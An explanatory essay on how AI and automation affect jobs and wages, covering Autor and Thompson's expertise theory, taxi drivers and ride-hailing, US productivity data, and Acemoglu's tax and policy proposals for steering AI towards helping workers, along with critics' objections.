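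Autor and Thompson's explanation assumes that workers must do all the remaining tasks in their occupation. If a job still includes one hard task, someone who can't do that task can't have the job, however many easy tasks it includes. Automating the last hard task opens the job to that person. The same task can be easy in one job and hard in another. Proofreading is a minor chore for a professor but a large part of an editorial assistant's expertise, so software that proofreads could help the professor and lower the assistant's pay.

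They tested this on 303 occupations by comparing job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. To measure expertise, they scored the words in each description, giving higher scores to words rare in everyday use and specific to a few subjects. The scores are crude for individual tasks. In examples from Autor and Thompson's 2026 lecture, singing a cappella scores 11.25, while monitoring the arrival and departure of aircraft scores only 4.15. But the scores predict pay fairly well when averaged over an occupation. In 2018, occupations one standard deviation higher in expertise paid about 31% more, or about 17% more after allowing for education and the broad type of occupation.

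Changes over time also matched the theory. In the essay *Beyond Job Displacement* (2025), Autor and Thompson report that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%. Employment tended to fall in occupations that came to require more expertise and to rise in those that came to require less. Counting tasks alone would not reveal this pattern, because occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink whether the tasks were easy or hard.

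Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. If five clerks earn $12 an hour, five earn $18, and the lower-paid five leave, the average rises from $15 to $18. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge another possible reason why the number of accounting clerks fell, which is that each clerk could do more work but customers did not want that much more of it.

The theory doesn't yet clearly explain AI's effects on work. The US payroll data look somewhat like automation of the easy part, since employers are hiring fewer beginners and keeping experienced workers. But that kind of automation should raise pay, and base pay has hardly moved. The call-centre assistant looks more like automation of the hard part, which should eventually bring in more workers at lower pay. The effect can also change within one occupation. Amazon's software first took most of the thinking out of warehouse work, which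 made it easy to hire people. As robots take over the picking and carrying, the jobs could become fewer, more technical and better paid.

### What happened to taxi drivers

Ride-hailing apps automated knowing the streets, a hard part of driving a taxi. Between 2000 and 2018, US drivers' earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average while the number of drivers grew, though published figures differ on how much it grew.

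The number of drivers increased by at least about 150% from its 2000 level, much more than the increase of around 60% stated in the text of the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. The figures in the paper's endnote, 288,971 for 2000 and 780,371 for 2018, give an increase of 170%. The 60% may come from dividing the increase by the 2018 number instead of the 2000 number, which gives 63%. The title of a slide in Autor and Thompson's lecture gives 209%, which comes from subtracting one percentage change since 1980 from another. The chart on the slide implies about 149%.

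Drivers' hourly pay may have fallen less than their annual earnings. Annual earnings dropped from 67% to 55% of the average, a relative loss of 18%, but according to the lecture, relative hourly wages fell by only about 5%. If both figures are right, much of the drop in annual earnings came from drivers working fewer hours, which is plausible because many people drive for an app part-time.

These averages also mix existing drivers with new ones. To measure the effect on existing drivers, *Drivers of disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compared US cities that Uber entered at different times. Conventional taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% after Uber arrived, relative to earnings in cities it had not yet entered. Self-employment in taxi services rose by 50%, according to the Oxford Martin School's announcement of the research (2017).

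So existing drivers lost a moderate amount while many other people gained a way to earn money, as Autor and Thompson's theory predicts. But the apps also let drivers work without a medallion, the expensive permit that some cities required for a taxi. We can't tell from these figures how much of the change came from navigation software and how much from avoiding the permit.

### The productivity forecast and the data so far

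If AI were already replacing or assisting large numbers of workers, output per hour should be growing faster. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2024) predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each task. In an essay for Fortune (2024), he put these at about 4.6% and 14%, which gives roughly 0.66%. He then lowered the forecast to less than 0.53% because he expected later tasks to be harder for AI to learn.

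The forecast is only as accurate as those two numbers. If AI instead affected 20% of tasks and saved 30% on each, the gain would be 6%, about nine times as large. The method also counts only savings on existing tasks, so it would miss most of the value of a new drug that AI helped to discover.

US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, has grown at a fairly ordinary rate. The official figures, as reported by CME Group for 2023 and 2024, Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* for 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025* for the latest year, are:

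| Period | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 2.1% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

US productivity has grown by an average of about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. Growth was faster from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, at 2.7% a year, as Batten calculated in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. AI is unlikely to have started this acceleration, which began only a few months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had had time to reorganise their work around AI.

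Productivity growth looks better in the most recent quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported an annualised rate of 3.6%, which is what growth would be if it continued at the same pace for a year. Output per hour rose by about 0.9% in the quarter itself. Since growth over the whole year was 2.1%, the other three quarters must have averaged an annualised rate of about 1.6%. Quarterly figures vary too much to conclude much from one good quarter.

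None of this confirms Acemoglu's forecast, because the effect he predicted, less than 0.07 percentage points a year, is too small to detect in the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of labour productivity growth in 2025 by more than that within weeks, from 2.2% to 2.1%. Labour productivity can also rise because companies buy more equipment, even if total factor productivity, which Acemoglu forecast, doesn't change.

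The data fit less well with the view that AI is already having a very large effect. If it had added 1.5 percentage points to growth in the past year, productivity would have grown by only 0.6% without it, and people who hold this view would need to explain why the rest of the economy was doing so badly. One possible explanation is that employers are still spending a lot of staff time on training and reorganising work, which adds to hours worked before it adds to output. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, and Humlum and Vestergaard think Danish workplaces were at the bottom of one in 2024. If they are right, growth should rise well above 2% as this investment starts to raise output.

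## Whether governments can steer AI towards helping workers

Productivity figures can't yet show how AI will change the economy, but many economists want governments to act without waiting for clearer data. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published the four-sentence statement that Acemoglu signed. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and the researcher Tom Cunningham organised it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The signatories warn that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They agreed that "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" are needed to steer AI.

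The statement's signatories did not agree on any particular policy. Axios attributed its broad support to its being "tight and vague". The signatories included Paul Krugman on the left and Niall Ferguson on the right. Cowen also signed, despite his doubts about Acemoglu's diagnosis.

Acemoglu's own proposals are more specific. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues listed nine, which work in five different ways:

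| What the policy changes | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Prices | Tax hiring and automation equally |
| Demand | Support pro-worker AI in health care and education; build AI expertise in government |
| Research | Direct grants towards collaborative AI; hold competitions for prizes |
| Market structure | Enforce antitrust law more strictly |
| Rights | Give workers a say; protect their expertise from being copied; loosen licensing rules |

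In his August essay for *Nature*, Acemoglu named three priorities: neutral taxes, a public agency for AI, and legal rules for buying and selling data.

### How taxes affect the choice between a worker and a machine

The tax proposal has the most detailed evidence behind it. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that US taxes take between 25.5% and 33.5% of what employers spend on labour. The effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

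The labour rate comes mainly from a 15.3% payroll tax and an average income tax of about 10%. Another three percentage points come from benefits such as health insurance, because employees value a dollar of them at only about 65 cents. The higher figure of 33.5% includes the public benefits that people lose when they take a job.

The low rate on machines is harder to understand, because companies pay tax on their profits and shareholders pay tax again on dividends. The main reason is depreciation. A firm would normally deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profit over several years, as the machine wears out. Under "bonus depreciation" it can deduct much or all of the cost immediately. Suppose the corporate tax rate is 21% and a firm immediately deducts the full cost of a $100 machine. The deduction saves it $21 in tax, so it pays only 79% of the cost. It later keeps 79% of the machine's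 income after tax, so it earns the same rate of return as it would with no corporate tax. If it borrowed the money, it can also deduct the interest, which may turn the tax into a subsidy.

The rates on labour and machines are not directly comparable. Labour tax applies to the whole of a worker's pay, but the effective rate on a machine applies only to the return left after depreciation:

yearly cost of machine = price × (depreciation + required return / (1 − tax rate))

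For example, suppose a clerk costs her employer $48,000 a year, and she takes home about $35,800 after tax. A machine that could do her work costs $250,000. It loses 14% of its value each year, and investors want a 4% return after tax. Both rates are close to the paper's figures for equipment.

| Tax rates | Yearly cost of clerk | Yearly cost of machine | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | $35,800 | $45,000 | Clerk |
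| Labour 25.5%, machine 20% (2000) | $48,000 | $47,500 | Machine |
| Labour 25.5%, machine 10% (2010s) | $48,000 | $46,100 | Machine |
| Labour 25.5%, machine 5% (after 2017) | $48,000 | $45,500 | Machine |
| Both 25.5% | $48,000 | $48,400 | Clerk |
| Labour 18.2%, machine 26.7% | $43,700 | $48,600 | Clerk |

The last row uses the rates that Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo consider best for the economy. The clerk's take-home pay is the same in every row, so a cut in labour tax goes entirely to her employer. In practice she would probably get some of it.

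Buying the machine makes economic sense if the clerk finds another job in which her work is worth $48,000, since it frees up more valuable work for $45,000. If she can't find one, the purchase is wasteful, because the economy has spent $45,000 to free up time she would have sold for $35,800. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo are mainly worried about the second case, because they think taxes and other frictions already keep employment too low. The Tax Foundation, a US policy group, objects that they leave out the productive work supermarket staff can do once self-checkout machines free them from the tills.

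### How much neutral taxes would change

By the paper's estimates, moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to the best ones would raise employment by 4% and labour's share of income by 0.8 percentage points. The overall benefit would equal only about a 0.4% rise in consumption, because people would give up free time to work and the economy would lose some useful machines.

Acemoglu writes in *Nature* that US firms get a cost advantage of 20–25% by automating a task that a person and a machine could do at the same cost. In the example, a machine that cost the same as the clerk before tax would be about 25% cheaper after tax, at the rates that followed the 2017 reform. But it would still be about 20% cheaper if both rates were 25.5%, because most of the machine's yearly cost is depreciation, which is not taxed. The machine's price also includes the taxed wages of the people who built it, so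 the 20–25% figure overstates the tax bias towards automation.

Raising the tax on equipment from 5% to 25.5% would therefore increase its yearly cost by about 6%. For software, which loses value faster, the increase would be about 4%. That could stop a firm from buying a machine that barely pays for itself, but it would make no difference to an employer choosing between a clerk at $48,000 and an AI at $5,000.

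US tax law has changed several times since the paper appeared. The full write-off fell to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored it for equipment bought after 19 January of that year. Companies can also once again deduct the cost of US research immediately, including software development, after three years of having to spread it over five years. Payroll tax is still 15.3% and the federal corporate rate is still 21%, although new temporary deductions for tips and overtime lower the tax on some workers. By the paper's method, the rate on equipment should be back near 5%. Congress has therefore moved away from what Acemoglu recommends, but in the example, going back from 10% to 5% saves the firm only about $600 a year.

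### Objections to taxing automation

If governments can't adopt the best tax rates, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo would add an "automation tax" on machines doing tasks that people still do relatively well. They estimate that a tax of about 10%, with other taxes unchanged, would raise employment by 1.1%. They would not tax all robots, because better machines for already automated tasks can increase demand for the workers who do the remaining tasks.

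The economist Lawrence Katz, in a comment published with the paper, doubted that tax officials could tell these machines apart. Two programs in the same asset class might have opposite effects on workers, and firms would relabel their purchases to get the lower rate. In another comment, Eric Zwick pointed out that this had already happened with bonus depreciation, where a consulting industry had grown up to help companies reclassify parts of buildings as equipment. He expected an automation tax to create a lot of work for accountants.

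Zwick also cited evidence that tax breaks for equipment have not reduced employment overall. One study found that employment was 2% higher in US counties with high exposure to bonus depreciation than in counties with low exposure, while wages were no different. Another found that firms buying more equipment because of the tax break hired more skilled workers but employed fewer unskilled ones. ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, warned that higher taxes on machinery would significantly lower wage growth. These findings don't rule out a bias against labour, since a payroll tax cut of the same size might have created more jobs, but they make it risky to assume that ending the write-off would help workers by itself.

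The best rates also depend on how much less people would save and invest if taxes on capital rose. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo assume that the supply of capital responds about as much as the supply of labour. Zwick cited an earlier estimate at least nine times higher. Robert Hall, also at the discussion, suggested that with an unlimited supply the best tax on capital would be about 10%, roughly what it was in the 2010s. Restrepo replied that employment and welfare would still improve if capital responded more strongly. Acemoglu accepted that whether an automation tax was practical needed more thought, and said that governments could instead reduce the subsidy to capital and cut payroll taxes. That is easier to defend, because lower payroll taxes would help the clerk even if the rest of the theory were wrong.

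### Buying different AI

Governments can also create demand for the tools they want. The United States spent $4.9 trillion on health care in 2023, and public insurance programmes paid 43% of it. Public money covers about 92% of spending on schools. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that governments set goals for AI that supports nurses and teachers, buy tools that meet them, and adjust what public insurance pays for care by nurse practitioners who use AI. Governments would need more in-house experts to do this well.

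The paper describes as a precedent the 2009 federal law that rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. About 10% of hospitals had such records beforehand, and nearly all had them within a decade. The law shows that public money can speed up adoption, but it is a poor example of helping workers. The 57 US doctors observed in a 2016 study spent almost two hours on records and desk work for every hour with patients.

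The paper's other precedent, a federal subsidy for internet connections in schools, has a similar weakness. Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan found that the subsidy brought many more California classrooms online but had no measurable effect on test scores.

Vaccines are a more encouraging case. Amy Finkelstein studied policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, including the 1993 decision by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to pay for flu shots. Clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold. So a large public buyer can change what companies develop, at least when it is clear what the product has to do. To encourage pro-worker AI, a health programme would have to specify its requirements just as clearly. It could, for example, pay for a diagnostic assistant only if nurses using it treated conditions they previously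 had to refer to a doctor, with results at least as good.

### Funding research and holding competitions

Acemoglu and colleagues want research grants to support AI that collaborates with people without eroding their judgement or skills. They consider the federal government's spending on AI research, close to $3 billion a year between 2022 and 2024, enough to make a difference. Two start-ups that promise collaborative AI, Thinking Machines Lab and Humans&, have together raised almost as much as the government spent in a year. Federal money could still pay for studies that companies have little reason to run, such as a trial that follows apprentices for ten years.

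In *Nature*, Acemoglu proposes agencies in the United States, Britain and the European Union, partly modelled on the US National Institutes of Health. The agencies would study AI's social effects, write guidelines and fund neglected lines of research. Three years earlier, in *Written Testimony* to the US Senate (Acemoglu, 2023), he suggested a similar body called the "National Institutes of Computing".

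Both the testimony and the February paper recommend competitions like those run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. No car finished DARPA's first desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, but five finished the following year, and many of the engineers went on to found the driverless-car industry. The races are good evidence that a prize can direct research, but they directed it towards replacing drivers. It is also much easier to judge whether a car has finished a race than whether a tool has made somebody's expertise more valuable.

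China often subsidises many competing firms and lets most of them fail. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that the US political system would tolerate so many publicly funded failures.

### What clean energy shows about steering

The best evidence that governments can change the direction of innovation comes from clean energy. Philippe Aghion and colleagues examined car patents across 80 countries and found that firms facing higher fuel prices, including tax, invented more electric and hybrid technology and less petrol and diesel technology. Firms also tended to continue with the kind of technology they had worked on before. Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre estimated that the European carbon market raised low-carbon patenting by up to 10% among the companies it regulated. Because the market covered few of the companies that patent such technology, it raised total European low-carbon patenting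 by only about 1%.

Subsidies for buyers had a more visible effect. Germany and other countries paid generously for solar power from the early 2000s, Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand, and the price of solar panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s.

Acemoglu uses this parallel in his tax paper. In an earlier model of climate policy, he and other co-authors showed that if dirty technology starts far ahead, a carbon tax is not enough and governments should also subsidise clean research. By the same reasoning, if past policy has given automation a head start, equal taxes would come too late to correct the direction of research. The tax paper leaves the size of this effect to future work.

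Clean energy shows that incentives can greatly redirect innovation, but pro-worker AI would be much harder to target. An inspector can measure the carbon dioxide from a power station, and a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. No comparable measure exists for how far a program replaces workers, and the same program can replace people in one firm and assist them in another.

### Competition, data and licensing

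Acemoglu and colleagues also want governments to scrutinise mergers and prevent dominant AI companies from pricing rivals out of the market. They think this would make start-ups less dependent on companies that profit from automation. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in translation in Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), Acemoglu also proposes a tax on digital advertising to weaken the largest platforms.

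More competition would probably lower the price of AI and leave sellers with less of the gain, but it is less clear that competition would change what they sell. Companies competing to automate invoice processing, for example, would automate more of it than a monopoly would.

The data proposals address a more direct threat, AI that companies train on their own employees' work. Acemoglu wants legislation to establish who owns such data, so that workers could charge for it and companies would have a reason to invest in better data. An individual right would do little to protect a radiologist if other radiologists sold their own records, but radiologists who bargained together could demand a higher price or conditions on how the company used the data.

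Acemoglu and colleagues support data rights, which keep expertise scarce, but also looser licensing, which would make it less scarce by letting nurse practitioners do more of what doctors do. Patients would probably benefit from looser licensing, but as Gans remarks, a doctor would not consider it pro-worker.

### What unions have won

Acemoglu and colleagues propose a role for unions, along with safety rules that limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring, but offer few other details on how workers should get a say in AI. Some unions have already negotiated more specific terms.

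Hollywood's writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023. The contract that ended the strike barred studios from treating AI as a writer or making writers use it, and required them to disclose any AI-generated material they gave writers. Writers could use AI themselves if the studio agreed. The contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on old scripts. It gave writers control over the tool, which is close to what advocates of collaborative AI want, but it couldn't make studios hire them. The writers' union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one, mainly because the strike stopped production and studios ordered fewer shows.

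Hotel and casino workers in Las Vegas took a different approach that year. Their contracts provide $2,000 in severance for each year of service if technology eliminates a job. This works like an automation tax without requiring anyone to classify the technology. If the clerk in the earlier example had worked for ten years under such a contract, her employer would owe her $20,000. The machine saves about $2,500 a year, so the employer would need eight years to recover the payment. With a machine that saved $40,000 a year, it would need six months. The clause therefore mainly discourages automation that saves little.

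Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so few can negotiate terms like these. New America's *Working People Need Standing to Shape the AI Economy* (2026) argues that workers will have influence only if someone organises and funds groups to represent them where companies and governments make decisions. The contracts restrict how employers use AI but have little effect on what developers build.

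### Whether officials would be steering blindly

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied to the July statement with "You must be kidding". He objected that policymakers would act "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and blamed those who steered nuclear power for destroying it.

The steam engine only partly supports Cochrane's argument, because government was involved throughout. Parliament extended James Watt's patent monopoly in 1775, to last until 1800, and banned trade unions in 1799. Acemoglu told the Senate that real incomes stagnated and working hours rose during much of the early Industrial Revolution, and that workers' lives improved after 1850 alongside wider voting rights, legal unions and public health measures. But Cochrane's point about foresight still holds, since no member of Parliament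 in 1775 could have predicted what steam would do to employment.

*AI*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), argues that to identify a technology that displaces workers for little gain, an official would have to predict how employers will use it, how much it will raise output, whether other firms will hire more people because of it, and what later inventions it will make possible. AT&T's mechanical telephone switches, for instance, replaced telephone operators, who held one of the most common jobs for American women. The operators who lost their jobs were less likely to be working years later, and those who found new jobs tended to earn less, though later generations of young women found other work. The switches also led to the digital ones that modern telecommunications depend on. EIG concludes that governments should help displaced workers and leave the technology alone.

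The policies differ greatly in how much foresight they require. An automation tax requires a lot, because officials have to classify each machine, while equal tax rates require hardly any. In Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary of the tax paper, Acemoglu says that removing the distortion means "leaving automation decisions in the private sector". Research grants fall in between, since a government can fund 50 projects and expect most to fail. Korinek responds to calls for patience that AI may give societies only a few years to adapt, so those who wait for certainty will be too late.

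The US National Science Foundation made the future of work one of the "10 Big Ideas" it used to set its priorities, and its programme on the subject funded research on technology to augment workers. So EIG is not entirely right that officials reviewing grants don't ask how a technology will affect demand for labour.

Gans also sees no clear link between the market failures in the February paper and its "laundry list" of policies. Economists justify fossil fuel policies, by contrast, by pointing to pollution, which the market fails to price. His criticism seems right for some items, since almost any government could use more AI expertise. But the tax proposal corrects a specific distortion, and severance clauses make employers bear some of a cost that would otherwise fall on workers.

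### Protected incumbents and foreign competition

Rules meant to help workers could end up protecting large companies. EIG points out that AI developers know far more about the technology than regulators do, and that vague goals make it easier for developers to shape the rules. A company with a thousand lawyers could document that its product was pro-worker, while a start-up with ten employees might not manage the paperwork. Occupations can also use rules to protect themselves. US doctors, for example, have long resisted letting nurse practitioners do more. To counter these risks, Acemoglu and colleagues propose public expertise, open competitions and looser licensing. Simple measures such as a uniform tax rate are probably a better defence, because they give lobbyists fewer definitions to influence.

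A tax on automation that is meant to protect jobs could reduce employment in industries that compete internationally. Katz cited French evidence that automation increased employment in these industries, even for less skilled workers, but not in others. If a French factory does not automate and loses its customers to a foreign one that does, its workers lose their jobs anyway.

This is a good argument against penalising automation on its own. It does not apply to payroll tax cuts, which lower exporters' costs, or to research that makes workers more productive. It applies less to hospitals and schools, which face little foreign competition and are where Acemoglu and colleagues would start.

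### Leaving the direction to the market

Unger and Narayanan propose a "bottom-up, market-driven approach" to steering AI, which would rely on businesses choosing collaborative AI because it works better for them. Officials would not have to decide what counts as pro-worker, and developers would find out quickly whether anyone wanted their products. Anthropic's company interviews only partly support this approach. Reorganising roles around AI often benefited companies, but they also hired less, so what is best for a business is not necessarily best for workers.

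The INET research network also suggests giving developers better guidance on how particular design choices affect jobs, which would not require a law. Many developers want to benefit society, and they could learn about these effects much as they already learn to avoid biased algorithms. The guidance would help when two designs are equally profitable, but it would do little when replacing people is more profitable.

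A market-led approach works best if collaborative tools are profitable but unfamiliar. Public buyers could then help by trying them first and publishing the results. But better information would not persuade firms that automate to avoid paying workers more than the market rate.

### What governments had adopted by late 2026

In August 2026, Acemoglu was still calling for neutral taxes, an AI agency and data rules. Some of the other measures are partly in place, often for reasons unrelated to pro-worker AI.

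| Proposal | Position |
|---|---|
| Equal taxes on labour and machines | Not adopted in the US, which made the full write-off for equipment permanent in 2025 |
| Public purchasing of pro-worker AI | Proposed in February 2026 |
| AI agency modelled on the National Institutes of Health | Proposed |
| Tax on digital advertising | Austria introduced one in 2020 and the US state of Maryland in 2022; proposed for the US as a whole |
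| Rights over expertise data | Proposed; US courts have been applying existing copyright law |
| Worker voice | German works councils gained the right to consult an expert on AI in 2021; some US unions have negotiated terms |
| Limits on workplace surveillance | The EU banned most AI that infers employees' emotions in 2025 |
| Looser licensing | More than half of US states let nurse practitioners work without a doctor's supervision, mostly under laws that predate current AI |

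Existing law is far from what Acemoglu wants, as the court cases show. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors because it had downloaded pirated copies of their books. The judge had already ruled that the company could lawfully train a model on books it had bought, so a writer whose book it bought would receive only the usual royalty on one copy.
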